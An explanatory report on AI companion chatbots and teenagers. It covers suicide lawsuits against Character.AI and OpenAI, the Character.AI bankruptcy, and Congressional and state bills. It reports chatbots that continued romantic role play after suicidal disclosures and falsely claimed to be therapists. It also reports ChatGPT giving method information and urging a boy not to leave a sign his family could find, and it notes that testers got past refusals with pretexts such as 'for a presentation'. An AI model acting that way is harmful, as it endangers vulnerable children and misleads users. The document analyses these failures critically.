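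The psychologist Amy Orben, one of the best-known sceptics, analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents with Andrew Przybylski in 2019. They found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, and that regularly eating potatoes was linked to lower well-being almost as strongly. Twenge and colleagues replied that this method understated the harm, partly because it combined social media with television and other screen use.

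Social media use can explain a tiny share of the variation in depression even if heavy users have twice the risk. Suppose that half of all teenagers are heavy users, and that 4% of heavy users and 2% of the others are severely depressed. Heavy use then explains only about 0.3% of the variation, because most teenagers in both groups are not severely depressed. But if social media were the cause of the difference, it would mean around 210,000 more severely depressed teenagers in a country with about 21 million teenagers.

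Candice Odgers, another psychologist, has questioned that "if". In a 2024 review in *Nature* of Jonathan Haidt's book *The Anxious Generation*, Odgers wrote that researchers had looked for large effects and found associations that were absent, small or mixed. Odgers argued that young people who already have mental health problems use social media more, or use it differently. The study of 11,876 children is evidence against that explanation for depression, but the effects it found were small, as Odgers would expect.

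Radesky cited a Pew survey of teenagers in which 48% thought social media had a mostly negative effect on people their age. Only 19% said it hurt their own mental health, but 45% said it hurt their sleep.

Researchers still disagree about how much harm social media does, despite years of study. Research on chatbots faces the same difficulties with less data, so a few short trials cannot show that chatbots do more harm.

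### Comparing the two

Social media reaches far more children than companion chatbots do. Radesky cited Pew's finding that 61% of American teenagers use TikTok every day, while 9% ever use Character.AI. If those were the only two products, Character.AI would have to harm each user about seven times as much as TikTok does to cause the same total harm. Counting teenagers who confide in ChatGPT would narrow the gap, but social media would still have many more users.

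Intensity is harder to compare. About one in five teenagers told Pew they were on TikTok almost constantly. Fang and colleagues cite an estimate that people spend about four times as long with companion chatbots as with ChatGPT. An hour of confiding in a character that professes love could plausibly affect a child more than an hour of dance videos, but a trial would have to test that.

Social media is the more obvious source of harm from other people. Classmates can humiliate a child in front of the whole school, strangers can make contact, and children can compare themselves with prettier or richer people in their feeds. A private chat with a companion has no audience, which avoids public humiliation but also means no friend will notice if the conversation turns to self-harm, as it did in some of the cases that have reached the courts. Pupils can also use other AI tools to be cruel to each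 other, most obviously by making fake sexual images of one another.

The possible benefits differ too. Social media can keep a teenager in touch with friends who have moved away, or help one with a rare illness find others who have it. A companion chatbot can improve a teenager's bad mood at 2 a.m. without judging them, and it might help a shy one prepare for a difficult conversation. The UBC trial suggests that contact with a real person relieves loneliness more than a chatbot does, even if that person is a stranger who is less sympathetic.

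Twenge's ranking is therefore a judgment rather than a research finding, and she presented it that way. It is reasonable for someone who gives most weight to what might happen to an isolated child, or who wants to act before companions become as common as TikTok. Someone more concerned with how many children are now affected has better reason to put social media first. Cantwell's summary that AI is "way worse" went beyond what her witnesses had shown.

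## What do the suicides and the lawsuits show?

The published messages are good evidence that chatbots failed to direct suicidal teenagers to people who could help them, and sometimes steered them away from those people. They are weaker evidence that the chatbots caused the deaths. Character.AI and Google settled five of the families' lawsuits around the time of the January hearing, before any jury could consider that question.

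The three news reports that Radesky cited in her written testimony were about Sewell Setzer III, Adam Raine and the Texas boy whose mother testified as Jane Doe at an earlier hearing in September 2025. Juliana Peralta, the 13-year-old daughter of Cynthia Montoya, died before Sewell and Adam, but her family did not sue until 15 September 2025, the day before that hearing.

The public has seen only parts of these conversations, mostly excerpts that the families' lawyers chose for their complaints. A complaint, the document that starts a lawsuit, contains one side's claims before a court has tested them.

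### Sewell Setzer III

Sewell, a 14-year-old from Orlando, Florida, died in February 2024. He had spent months talking to characters on Character.AI, especially one based on a *Game of Thrones* character. In the published messages, the character took part in romantic and sexual role play with him. When he mentioned suicide, it told him at one point not to talk that way. On his last night, he asked what would happen if he came home to it right away, and it urged him to.

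Those last messages do not mention suicide, and a program continuing a love story could easily produce such a reply. But Sewell had told the character about his suicidal thoughts before, and the app had not interrupted the story or brought in an adult.

His mother, Megan Garcia, described this in sworn testimony that appears in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025). She said that the chatbot never told Sewell it was not human or that he should get help from a person, and that it falsely claimed to be a licensed psychotherapist. She alleges that Character.AI designed its chatbots to seem human and keep children engaged, and that this design caused his death. She also told the senators that she had not been allowed to read her son's final messages because the company claimed they were trade secrets.

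Character.AI said it was heartbroken by the death but denied the allegations. It told CBS News in 2024 that Sewell had used an editing feature to rewrite some of the character's replies, including the most sexually graphic ones. Sewell had seen a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder. His family attributes his decline to the app, but a defence lawyer could present the diagnosis as another cause of his death.

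### Adam Raine

Adam, a 16-year-old from California, died in April 2025. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork the previous autumn and later told it about his suicidal thoughts. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, found the conversations on his phone and sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court that August.

In the messages they published, ChatGPT sometimes urged Adam to seek help, but it also gave him information about suicide methods and offered to help him write a note. When Adam said he wanted to leave a sign of his plans where his family would find it and stop him, ChatGPT asked him not to. This is the most damaging exchange in the three cases, because ChatGPT discouraged something that might have led to his rescue.

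Matthew Raine told the Senate that ChatGPT had mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam had. The count includes replies that discouraged suicide or gave a crisis line, so it does not show how often ChatGPT encouraged suicide. The family also alleges that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, but that the company did not end the conversations or alert anyone. If the allegation is correct, OpenAI could detect the risk but did not respond adequately.

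In October 2025, the Raines added an allegation about OpenAI's published rules for its models. They said the company had once told ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm, but in May 2024 told it not to change the subject or quit the conversation. The family sees this as putting engagement before safety. The change also has an innocent explanation, since a suicidal person may feel rejected if a chatbot abruptly stops replying. But ChatGPT could stay in the conversation without giving information about methods.

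OpenAI denied responsibility in its formal answer in November 2025. It said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had suicidal thoughts for years before using it, and that he told ChatGPT people had ignored him when he reached out to them. It also said he had broken its terms by using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and getting around its safety measures. The family's lawyer replied that OpenAI had no explanation for the last hours of Adam's life.

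The chatbot could have made more than 100 referrals and also given the reply about hiding his plans. A chatbot that usually gives good advice can still give terrible advice at the worst moment, and the number of good replies does not make up for it.

### Juliana Peralta

Juliana lived in Colorado and died in November 2023, after about three months on Character.AI. She had confided mostly in Hero, a chatbot based on a video game character. Her mother said on CBS's *60 Minutes* in December 2025 that Juliana had told Hero 55 times that she felt suicidal, and that it had never given her a resource for help.

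In one published exchange, Hero discouraged her from thinking of suicide as a solution and said the two of them would work through it together. The reply was kind, but it offered a 13-year-old help from a fictional character in a medical emergency. A better reply would have told her plainly that Hero was software, asked her to go to an adult immediately, and given her a crisis line such as 988, which anyone in the United States can call or text.

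The family also alleges that characters drew Juliana into sexual conversations and away from her family and friends. Character.AI said it could not comment on the lawsuit but cared about its users' safety. Google, which the family also sued, said it had no role in designing or running the app.

The complaint, which Law360 lists as *Montoya et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*, was one of three that families filed in federal courts that day, two in Colorado and one in New York.

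### What the families would have had to prove

The families relied mainly on product liability, the law that lets people sue over dangerous cars or medicines. A product has a *defective design* if it is unreasonably dangerous even when made as planned. Lawyers often try to prove this by pointing to a safer design the company could have used. Garcia's examples of defective design included characters that claimed to be human and the lack of effective age checks.

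*Failure to warn* means the company did not tell users or parents about a danger it knew or should have known about. Jane Doe testified that when her son downloaded Character.AI in 2023, Apple's store advertised it as suitable from age 12. *Negligence* means failing to take reasonable care. A family suing over a defective design may not have to prove carelessness, but under all three theories it must prove that the defect, lack of warning or carelessness helped cause the harm.

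The companies have several possible defences:

| Defence | The argument | The difficulty with it |
|---|---|---|
| Free speech | The First Amendment protects a chatbot's words, as it protects a novel's | A family can attack features such as missing age checks instead of the words |
| Section 230 | A 1996 law protects websites from liability for what other people post | The company's own model writes the replies |
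| Terms of use | The user agreed to rules or to limits on liability | Minors can often cancel contracts they have agreed to |
| Other causes | Illness, bullying or family trouble led to the death | A death can have several causes, and the law may hold a company responsible for one of them |

Character.AI did not rely on Section 230 when it asked the court to dismiss Garcia's case. OpenAI did raise it in answering the Raines.

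Jane Doe said that Character.AI forced her family into arbitration, a private process outside the courts, by arguing that her son had accepted its terms of use at 15. Those terms capped the company's liability at $100. She said the company then refused to take part in the arbitration.

### The ruling in Garcia's case

The most important ruling came on 21 May 2025, when Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed most of Garcia's claims to continue. At that stage a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they would justify a lawsuit. Conway therefore did not decide whether Character.AI had caused Sewell's death.

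She said she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that a chatbot's output is speech, which left the company free to argue the point again later. She also accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech. She treated Character.AI as a product for Garcia's claims about the app's design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. On that basis, a company might be liable for failing to check a child's age but not for a character's gloomy view of life. The distinction is harder to apply to a character that says it loves a child, because the designers produced that effect through words.

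Conway also let claims against Google continue. Garcia argued that Google had helped build the technology. Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had worked at Google before starting the company and later returned. Other judges do not have to follow Conway's ruling, and no appeals court reviewed it before the case ended.

### The settlements

On 7 January 2026, eight days before the hearing, news outlets reported that Character.AI and Google had agreed to settle lawsuits. Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), a reprint of a CNN story, counted five cases, including Garcia's. The settlements covered cases in Florida, Texas, Colorado and New York, so Montoya's was almost certainly among them.

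Conway dismissed Garcia's case that month and gave the parties time to complete the agreement, according to *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits*, a page on a class-action website. The terms are confidential. Companies settle to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial as well as the risk of losing, so a settlement is not an admission that the product killed anyone. Because the case settled, no jury heard the evidence, and Conway's questions about speech remain unanswered.

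The Kentucky Attorney General (2026) sued Character.AI the day after news of the settlements, alleging that its product "encourages suicide, self-injury, isolation, and psychological manipulation". A state can ask a court to change how a company operates, which a family that has settled for money may no longer be able to do.

### Character.AI's limits on minors

Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would stop under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its characters. It first limited these conversations to two hours a day, then removed the feature for under-18s by 25 November. Teenagers could still make stories and videos with the characters. The company said it would estimate users' ages and ask some people for more proof of age.

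This change went much further than the suicide-prevention pop-ups the company had added earlier, because it removed the kind of conversation Sewell and Juliana had. It came about two years after Juliana's death. By the time the senators met in January, the best-known companion app had already withdrawn its main feature from minors, at least officially. The change does not prove that the old product was defective, and US courts generally do not let a family use later safety improvements as proof of an earlier defect, because that would give companies a reason not to fix dangerous products.

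### The bankruptcy

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 under Chapter 11, which lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells its assets. It had more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* quoted Character.AI's chief executive blaming "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds".

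The lawsuits probably were not the main reason for Character.AI's bankruptcy. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays figures from the chief executive's court declaration that Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026) had reported. The company spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025, while its total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. By August 2026 it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. It would have needed new investors even if nobody had sued it, though the lawsuits probably made them harder to find.

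Disney agreed to pay $20 million, mainly for a licence to use some of Character.AI's technology. *Disney Wants Character.AI's Tech Without Its Lawsuits* (Park, 2026) summarised a *Wired* report that Disney had asked Character.AI to go bankrupt so that Disney could acquire assets without the legal claims. The court-approved notice in Character.AI's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) mentions an agreement between the two companies dated 18 September, more than three weeks before the bankruptcy filing. This confirms that they were working together before the filing, but not who proposed bankruptcy.

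The rest of the business went to auction on 1 December. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winner, which bid "over $32 million in cash and other valuable consideration" and plans to keep the app running. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part at $24.7 million. The court still has to approve both sales at a hearing on 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete them around the end of the month.

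### What the bankruptcy means for the families

A bankruptcy filing automatically pauses most lawsuits against the company. Families with unresolved claims have to join the other creditors, and those without security, such as a mortgage on the company's property, are usually paid after secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy. The two sales would bring in at most about $45 million in cash, less than the debts the company reported, so even a family that proved its whole case could receive only part of what a court decided it was owed.

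Character.AI wants to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances". If the judge agrees, families generally won't be able to sue the buyers for what the old company did. They would have to seek compensation from the sale money and any insurance. The buyers would still be responsible for any harm they cause after the purchase.

Families who have not yet connected a child's injury to the app are in a harder position, because they had no reason to follow the case. The order setting out the sale process came on 4 November, and objections were due two weeks later. In 2016 a federal appeals court in New York allowed some drivers to sue the new General Motors despite a similar sale order, because the old company had known of a dangerous ignition switch and had not properly notified them. The Delaware court does not have to follow that decision, but a family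 could cite it.

Bankruptcy does not automatically protect other defendants, so families can generally continue to sue Google, which has far more money than Character.AI ever had, unless they have already settled or the court extends the pause on lawsuits to Google. States can also usually continue lawsuits to enforce consumer protection laws, but they can collect money from the bankrupt company only through the bankruptcy process.

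The families who settled in January may already have their money. If Character.AI still owed them anything in October, they probably became creditors too. Outsiders cannot tell because the terms are confidential. Bot Mutiny examined early filings and found no explanation of what would happen to any of the lawsuits.

The dispute also covers children's conversations. Character.AI says it will not transfer under-18s' accounts or their data to the new owner. But it will transfer its AI models, and *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) argued that the court should first establish whether the company had built them with data it had no right to use. Attorneys general from 39 states and the District of Columbia filed a notice in the case, citing a test in which a Character.AI chatbot posing as a therapist told the user that anything they shared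 would stay "just between you and me".

### What is a sentinel event?

Radesky borrowed the term "sentinel cases" from hospitals, where a death or serious injury can lead staff to investigate without waiting to see whether more patients are harmed. She meant a rapid review, not the "immediate regulatory intervention" that IANS reported.

The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, expects a hospital to complete its analysis within 45 business days. The staff reconstruct what happened, look for weaknesses in equipment or procedures, and decide what to change. They can start without proving that a device caused the death, and their purpose is to prevent another death rather than to award damages.

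Reviewers of Sewell's case could have asked why the role play continued after he mentioned suicide and whether anyone at Character.AI had tested for that situation. They would have needed the full conversation, including the final messages that his mother could not read. Garcia sued in October 2024 and settled in January 2026, and the public still does not have the full record. A hospital-style review might have been more useful to other parents than the lawsuit, although the reviewers would need the power to demand the logs.

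### How many deaths would happen anyway?

Suicide is one of the leading causes of death among American teenagers, and most American teenagers now use chatbots. Some teenagers who die by suicide will therefore have used a chatbot recently, even if chatbots don't affect anyone's risk of suicide.

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reported a suicide rate of 9 per 100,000 among Americans aged 14 to 18 in 2021. That was the year before ChatGPT's release, so it is a useful estimate of the rate without modern chatbots. For the roughly 21 million people in that age group, it amounts to around 1,900 deaths a year.

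Now suppose that these teenagers use chatbots at the rates Pew found in late 2025 among those aged 13 to 17, that users have the same risk of suicide as everyone else, and that chatbots do nothing to change it. The expected number of deaths is the number of users multiplied by 9 in 100,000:

| Group | Share of teenagers | Number of users | Expected deaths a year with no chatbot effect |
|---|---|---|---|
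| Ever use any chatbot | 64% | 13.4 million | about 1,210 |
| Use one every day | about 30% | 6.3 million | about 570 |
| Have used one for emotional support or advice | 12% | 2.5 million | about 230 |
| Ever use Character.AI | 9% | 1.9 million | about 170 |

The groups overlap, so their deaths cannot be added together. The last row covers the period of the lawsuits, before Character.AI removed open-ended chat for minors.

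In this example, about 570 daily users would die by suicide each year, most of them within a day or so of using a chatbot. A recent conversation is therefore weak evidence by itself that a chatbot contributed to a death, and even 100 such cases would not prove that chatbots raise the suicide rate. A grieving parent who found the app on a child's phone would still understandably suspect it.

Even if chatbots had no effect, the number could be higher than 230, because unhappy teenagers seem more likely to confide in them. If the teenagers who sought emotional support from chatbots already had twice the average risk, about 450 of them would die by suicide each year.

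A real effect would also be hard to detect. By the same arithmetic, if Character.AI raised its users' risk of suicide by 10%, it would cause about 17 extra deaths a year. National statistics would not reveal them, because chance alone typically moves an annual total of 1,900 up or down by about 44. The suicide rate among Americans aged 15 to 24 fell from about 15 per 100,000 in 2021 to between 13 and 14 in 2023, while ChatGPT was spreading. That is evidence against a very large effect in those years, but it does not rule out harm from any particular product.

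### Why a single conversation can still matter

Statistics help estimate whether chatbots change the number of deaths, while a conversation log can show whether the product did something dangerous. Similarly, investigators know that a smoke alarm failed if it stayed silent during a fire, even if the alarm did not start the fire and the family might not have escaped anyway.

Even without national suicide data, it is clear that a chatbot should not advise a boy to hide his plans from his family. The reply could also have contributed to his death, because without it his parents might have found the sign and stopped him. This conversation is therefore much better evidence of causation than the fact that he used ChatGPT that week.

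This still does not establish what would have happened if ChatGPT had replied differently. Adam might have left the sign and his parents might have missed it, or he might have tried again later. Under California law, a company's conduct can be a "substantial factor" in a death without being the only cause, but not if the death would have happened without it. A jury would have to decide whether Adam would probably have died anyway, using the messages, medical records and testimony from people who knew him.

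The known cases are also a selected group. Families are more likely to sue when they find shocking messages, and people whom a chatbot helped do not file lawsuits. *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples et al., 2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, and 30 of them said Replika had stopped them from thinking about suicide. They were adults describing their own experiences, and there was no comparison group, so the study does not prove that Replika saved lives. Still, chatbots could plausibly prevent some deaths and contribute to others, and the total suicide rate would show only the net effect.

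### OpenAI's figures on conversations about suicide

OpenAI published its first estimates in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* in October 2025. It estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have a conversation with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that would be around 1.2 million people a week.

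The number is alarming, but any service that large will have many suicidal users. In a 2023 CDC survey, 20% of American high school students said they had seriously considered suicide in the previous year. OpenAI did not say how many of the 1.2 million were teenagers, and it warned that such rare conversations are hard to detect and count. The figure does not show whether people felt better or worse after talking to ChatGPT.

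Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had made a rougher calculation in an interview the month before, using the same reasoning as in the table. He said that about 15,000 people worldwide die by suicide each week and that a tenth of the world uses ChatGPT, so about 1,500 of the people who die each week may have been talking to it. He added that they had probably talked to it about suicide, but that does not follow, because many of them might have used it only for work or recipes.

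The estimates are more useful for showing how much the quality of the replies matters. If ChatGPT responded badly to 1% of the people in OpenAI's estimate, that would be about 12,000 people a week.

### How well do chatbots respond to teenagers in crisis?

OpenAI reported in the same publication that an updated version of GPT-5 gave acceptable replies in 91% of test conversations about self-harm and suicide, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were difficult, so the remaining 9% is not the failure rate in ordinary use. OpenAI also set the standard for an acceptable reply and ran the test.

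Outside testers found more serious problems. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as 13-year-olds for *Fake Friend* (2025) and asked ChatGPT about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. It sent 60 prompts repeatedly and judged 53% of the 1,200 replies harmful. Testers could often overcome a refusal by saying the information was for a presentation or a friend. They sent the repeated prompts through OpenAI's interface for software developers, which may lack some of the ordinary app's protections. Many of the prompts also asked directly for dangerous information. A teenager who said he was desperate, without asking for such information, might have received better answers.

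Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI in November 2025 using conversations more like a real teenager's. The chatbots generally responded well when a tester mentioned suicide explicitly in a single message. They did worse when the warning signs were scattered through a longer conversation, often treating each symptom separately or losing track of the danger. The testers concluded that teenagers should not use any of the four for mental health support.

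The difference matters because companion apps are built for long conversations, and in the test Wei described to the House, they did much worse than general-purpose chatbots. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation grew longer. A product could therefore pass a test made up of single questions and still fail a child who has been confiding in it for months.

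The companies have replaced most of the models in these tests, so the percentages do not describe today's chatbots. Newer models may well recognise a crisis more reliably. To find out whether they would have done better with Sewell or Adam, testers would need to run months-long conversations that mix suicidal remarks with homework, jokes and role play.

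## What have Congress and the states done since?

Congress has not passed a law on companion chatbots since the hearing. Senate committees have approved several bills on how minors use chatbots, and the House has passed a package of its own, but the two chambers disagree about how much legal responsibility technology companies should bear. Any bill that has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire. States have moved faster, and two had companion chatbot laws in force before the hearing.

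### What was already under way

New York passed the first state law on AI companions as part of its budget in May 2025, and it took effect on 5 November. It covers software designed to simulate a sustained human relationship by remembering earlier sessions, asking unprompted emotional questions and keeping up a conversation about personal matters. Companies must tell users that they are not talking to a human at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours if it continues. They must also have a procedure for recognising signs of suicidal thoughts and referring users to a crisis service. These requirements are the same for adults and children. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

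California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 243 on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, two weeks before the hearing. It defines a companion chatbot as one that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. California has a better case than New York for applying its law to ChatGPT, because its definition depends on what a product can do rather than what it is designed to do. SB 243 exempts customer service bots, some video game characters and simple voice assistants.

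Under SB 243, companies must publish a procedure for preventing their chatbots from producing content that encourages suicide. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also:

- tell the user that the chatbot is AI
- remind the user at least every three hours to take a break
- take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct

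Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. New York's law has no such provision.

On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064. It would have kept children from using any companion chatbot foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm, violence or eating disorders, or of having erotic exchanges with a child. Newsom said it could lead to a total ban on minors using such products. The Michigan bill that Radesky described to Cantwell contains almost the same list, so it looks like an attempt to pass in Michigan what Newsom had rejected.

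The FTC had also begun an inquiry on 11 September 2025, when it ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children, limit children's use and make money from engagement. The agency can demand such information for a study without accusing a company of breaking the law. These studies can take years. In December 2020 the FTC began a similar study of how social media companies use data, and it published its report in September 2024.

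### The GUARD Act

Hawley introduced the GUARD Act on 28 October 2025, eleven weeks before the Commerce Committee's hearing and six weeks after his own hearing with the bereaved parents. Medill (2026) described it as a response to cases in which AI companions had allegedly groomed children or driven them to suicide. According to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from his office, the Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 30 April 2026 while parents of children who had died or harmed themselves watched.

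The bill would ban AI companions for everyone under 18. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2026* (2026) defines an AI companion as a chatbot that simulates a sustained relationship or an emotional interaction in at least one of two ways. It may show persistent affection or respond to the user's "emotional disclosures", or it may have a lasting persona and present itself as a sentient being, a fictional character or a "social entity".

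A Character.AI character would clearly meet this definition. ChatGPT has no such persona, but it might qualify when a teenager confides in it every night, because the conversations involve emotional disclosures. OpenAI could argue that answering sympathetically does not simulate a relationship. A court would probably have to decide, and its ruling would affect far more teenagers than the 9% who told Pew they used Character.AI.

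A company offering a companion would have to:

1. Require every user to have an account.
2. Freeze existing accounts on the day the law takes effect.
3. Verify that each user is an adult before restoring the account or opening a new one. Asking for a date of birth would not be enough.
4. Refuse access to anyone it identifies as a minor, and check verified accounts again from time to time.

The committee's text requires age verification only for companion chatbots, not for all chatbots as Medill reported, although the uncertainty over ChatGPT means the requirement could reach well beyond apps sold as companions. Every chatbot would have to disclose at the start of a conversation that it is not human, and none could claim to be a licensed therapist, doctor or other professional. The therapist characters that Garcia and the attorneys general complained about would break the second rule.

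The bill would also create two criminal offences, each with a fine of up to $250,000. The first would be offering a chatbot that engages minors in sexually explicit conduct, and the second would be offering one that "solicits, induces, or coerces" minors into suicide, self-harm or serious violence. Both would apply to a company that knew its chatbot did this or recklessly disregarded the possibility, for example by ignoring repeated complaints.

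It is unclear whether the second offence would cover ChatGPT's request that Adam Raine not leave a sign for his family. Prosecutors would have to prove that the request amounted to soliciting or inducing suicide, and what OpenAI knew about how its product behaved.

The US Attorney General would enforce the age checks and the ban, with civil penalties of up to $250,000 for each violation. State attorneys general could ask a court to stop a violation but could not collect those penalties. Families would not get a new right to sue. The law would take effect 180 days after the president signed it.

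The U.S. Senate version reported by the committee keeps nearly the same wording. The bill went onto the Senate's calendar on 11 May, according to Bill Sponsor, a site that tracks legislation. That makes it eligible for a vote, but the majority leader decides whether and when to hold one.

### The CHATBOT Act

Cruz introduced the CHATBOT Act on 28 April 2026 with Schatz, the Utah Republican John Curtis and the California Democrat Adam Schiff. It would let minors keep using chatbots, including companions, if their parents agreed. The bill as introduced, the U.S. Senate's *Children’s Health, Advancement, Trust, Boundaries, and Oversight in Technology Act* (2026), covers AI that holds open-ended conversations and gives unscripted answers. It exempts customer service bots, technical assistance and products limited to education, so it does little to address Horvath's and Cherkin's objections to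 AI in schools.

A 12-year-old could use a covered chatbot only through a family account. The parent could limit the child's time, turn off notifications and rewards, block purchases and decide how long the chatbot remembers what the child has said. The parent could also read every conversation and receive an alert if the child tried to get around the controls. All these settings would start at the most protective level.

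For a 15-year-old, the company would have to notify a parent and get verifiable consent before opening an account. The parent could then choose a family account. Without a family account, the most protective settings would stay fixed, and a parent could withdraw consent at any time. The company would have to close existing accounts that did not meet these conditions and delete their data, but families would have 90 days to request a copy.

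One of the settings would let parents stop a chatbot from producing anything that is not a reply to the user. This would block the unprompted messages that Character.AI's characters sent to the supposed children in the ParentsTogether test, such as one saying that the character was growing impatient, at least on accounts that the company knew belonged to children.

That knowledge matters because the bill, like KOSMA, would not require companies to verify ages and relies on the same test of what a reasonable person would have known. A user who told a chatbot that she had a seventh-grade maths test tomorrow would have given a strong clue to her age, while one who claimed to be 25 and never mentioned school might not have.

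The original bill also has a gap for chatbots inside other products, because it applies to a website or app that provides a chatbot "as its primary function". This would cover Character.AI and ChatGPT, but Meta could argue that Instagram's primary function is sharing photos and videos, and that the bill therefore doesn't cover Meta AI within Instagram. The GUARD Act avoids the problem by covering anyone who offers the public a chatbot.

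The FTC would enforce the CHATBOT Act, and state attorneys general could sue over the rules on family accounts and parental consent. According to ArcaMax, the bill would not let families sue. It would take effect a year after becoming law.

The Senate Commerce Committee's one-page summary, *CHATBOT Act*, lists emotional dependency among the reported harms. The original bill would let parents limit the features that might cause it, but would not forbid a chatbot from encouraging it. The National Science Foundation would also study how chatbots affect children's relationships, including the effects of "sycophantic or excessively affirming behavior". This part needs redrafting, because the foundation would have two years to conduct the study but only one year to report the findings.

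### Two more Senate bills

Curtis and Schiff unveiled the SAFE KIDS Act, S. 4855, on 23 June. Curtis said the bill responded to concern about children relying on chatbots for emotional support and companionship, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026).

The U.S. Senate's *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026) puts more of the work on companies than the CHATBOT Act did when Cruz introduced it. It defines a child safety risk as "any reasonably foreseeable risk of a covered harm to a child". Because the risk only has to be foreseeable, it can count before any child has been hurt. The bill defines a safety policy as a public document in which the provider of an AI chatbot describes what it does to reduce such risks, including its privacy controls and parental settings. Families and regulators could compare that policy with what the chatbot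 does. The agency named in the bill is the FTC.

Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, and Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, announced a bill specifically on companion chatbots at the end of July. It would require safeguards for parents and prohibit chatbots from encouraging self-harm or having romantic interactions with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026). The bill falls between the Senate's two main approaches. A 15-year-old could still talk to a companion chatbot, which the GUARD Act would forbid, but the chatbot could not act as a boyfriend or girlfriend, even if a parent did not object.

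Neither bill was among those the Commerce Committee approved the following week. The committee added two amendments by Kim to the CHATBOT Act, so some of his ideas may have advanced that way. But its announcement lists them only by number.

### The votes of 5 August

The Senate Commerce Committee, which held the January hearing, met on 5 August to vote on child safety bills. It approved KOSA, the CHATBOT Act, the Youth AI Privacy Act and a bill on AI toys by voice vote, according to the committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*. Press releases called the votes unanimous, but the clerk does not record how each senator votes in a voice vote, so "unanimous" here means only that no senator forced a count. A fifth bill, on age checks for pornography sites, won 15 to 13 but needs another vote because too few senators attended in person.

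The Senate Commerce Committee strengthened the CHATBOT Act before approving it. Cruz said companies would now have to make reasonable efforts to stop chatbots from showing minors obscene material or facilitating suicidal thoughts. They would also have to refer suicidal children to crisis services and, if the child had a family account, notify the parents. The committee's *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor* describes the suicide rule more narrowly, as a duty to prevent chatbots from "materially assisting" suicide. The difference could matter in a case like Sewell Setzer's, where the chatbot character gave no practical help but urged him, on his last night, to come home to it.

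Senator Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act would ban advertising to minors in chatbots and limit how long chatbots can keep and use memories of a minor's conversations. *Senator Markey Celebrates Unanimous Committee Passage of His Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026), from the senator's office, said the bill would make companies build privacy and safety into chatbots for minors.

The main disagreement about chatbots that day was over memory. Cruz wanted parents to be able to choose a longer memory period, because a chatbot that remembers earlier lessons is more useful for learning a language. Cantwell replied that unlimited memory put children at risk, according to *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online* (Liu, 2026). Both had a point, because the memory that helps a tutor track a pupil's Spanish verbs can also help a companion bring up last week's quarrel with a friend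 and seem to know the child better than anyone else does. The committee approved the bill with a modified version of an amendment by Cruz.

The toy bill, by Democrat Tammy Duckworth of Illinois and Republican Lisa Murkowski of Alaska, would have the National Academies, which advise the government on science, study the risks to children. The FTC and the Consumer Product Safety Commission would then write a joint plan with recommendations for new rules. The bill itself would not restrict any product. Duckworth argued that existing toy standards deal mainly with physical hazards and barely address emotional or social harm. Her bill takes up the concern in Cantwell and Klobuchar's January letter.

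### Why the House and Senate disagree

The House passed its package, the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act, by 267 votes to 117 at the end of June. The package left out the duty of care that senators consider essential (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*).

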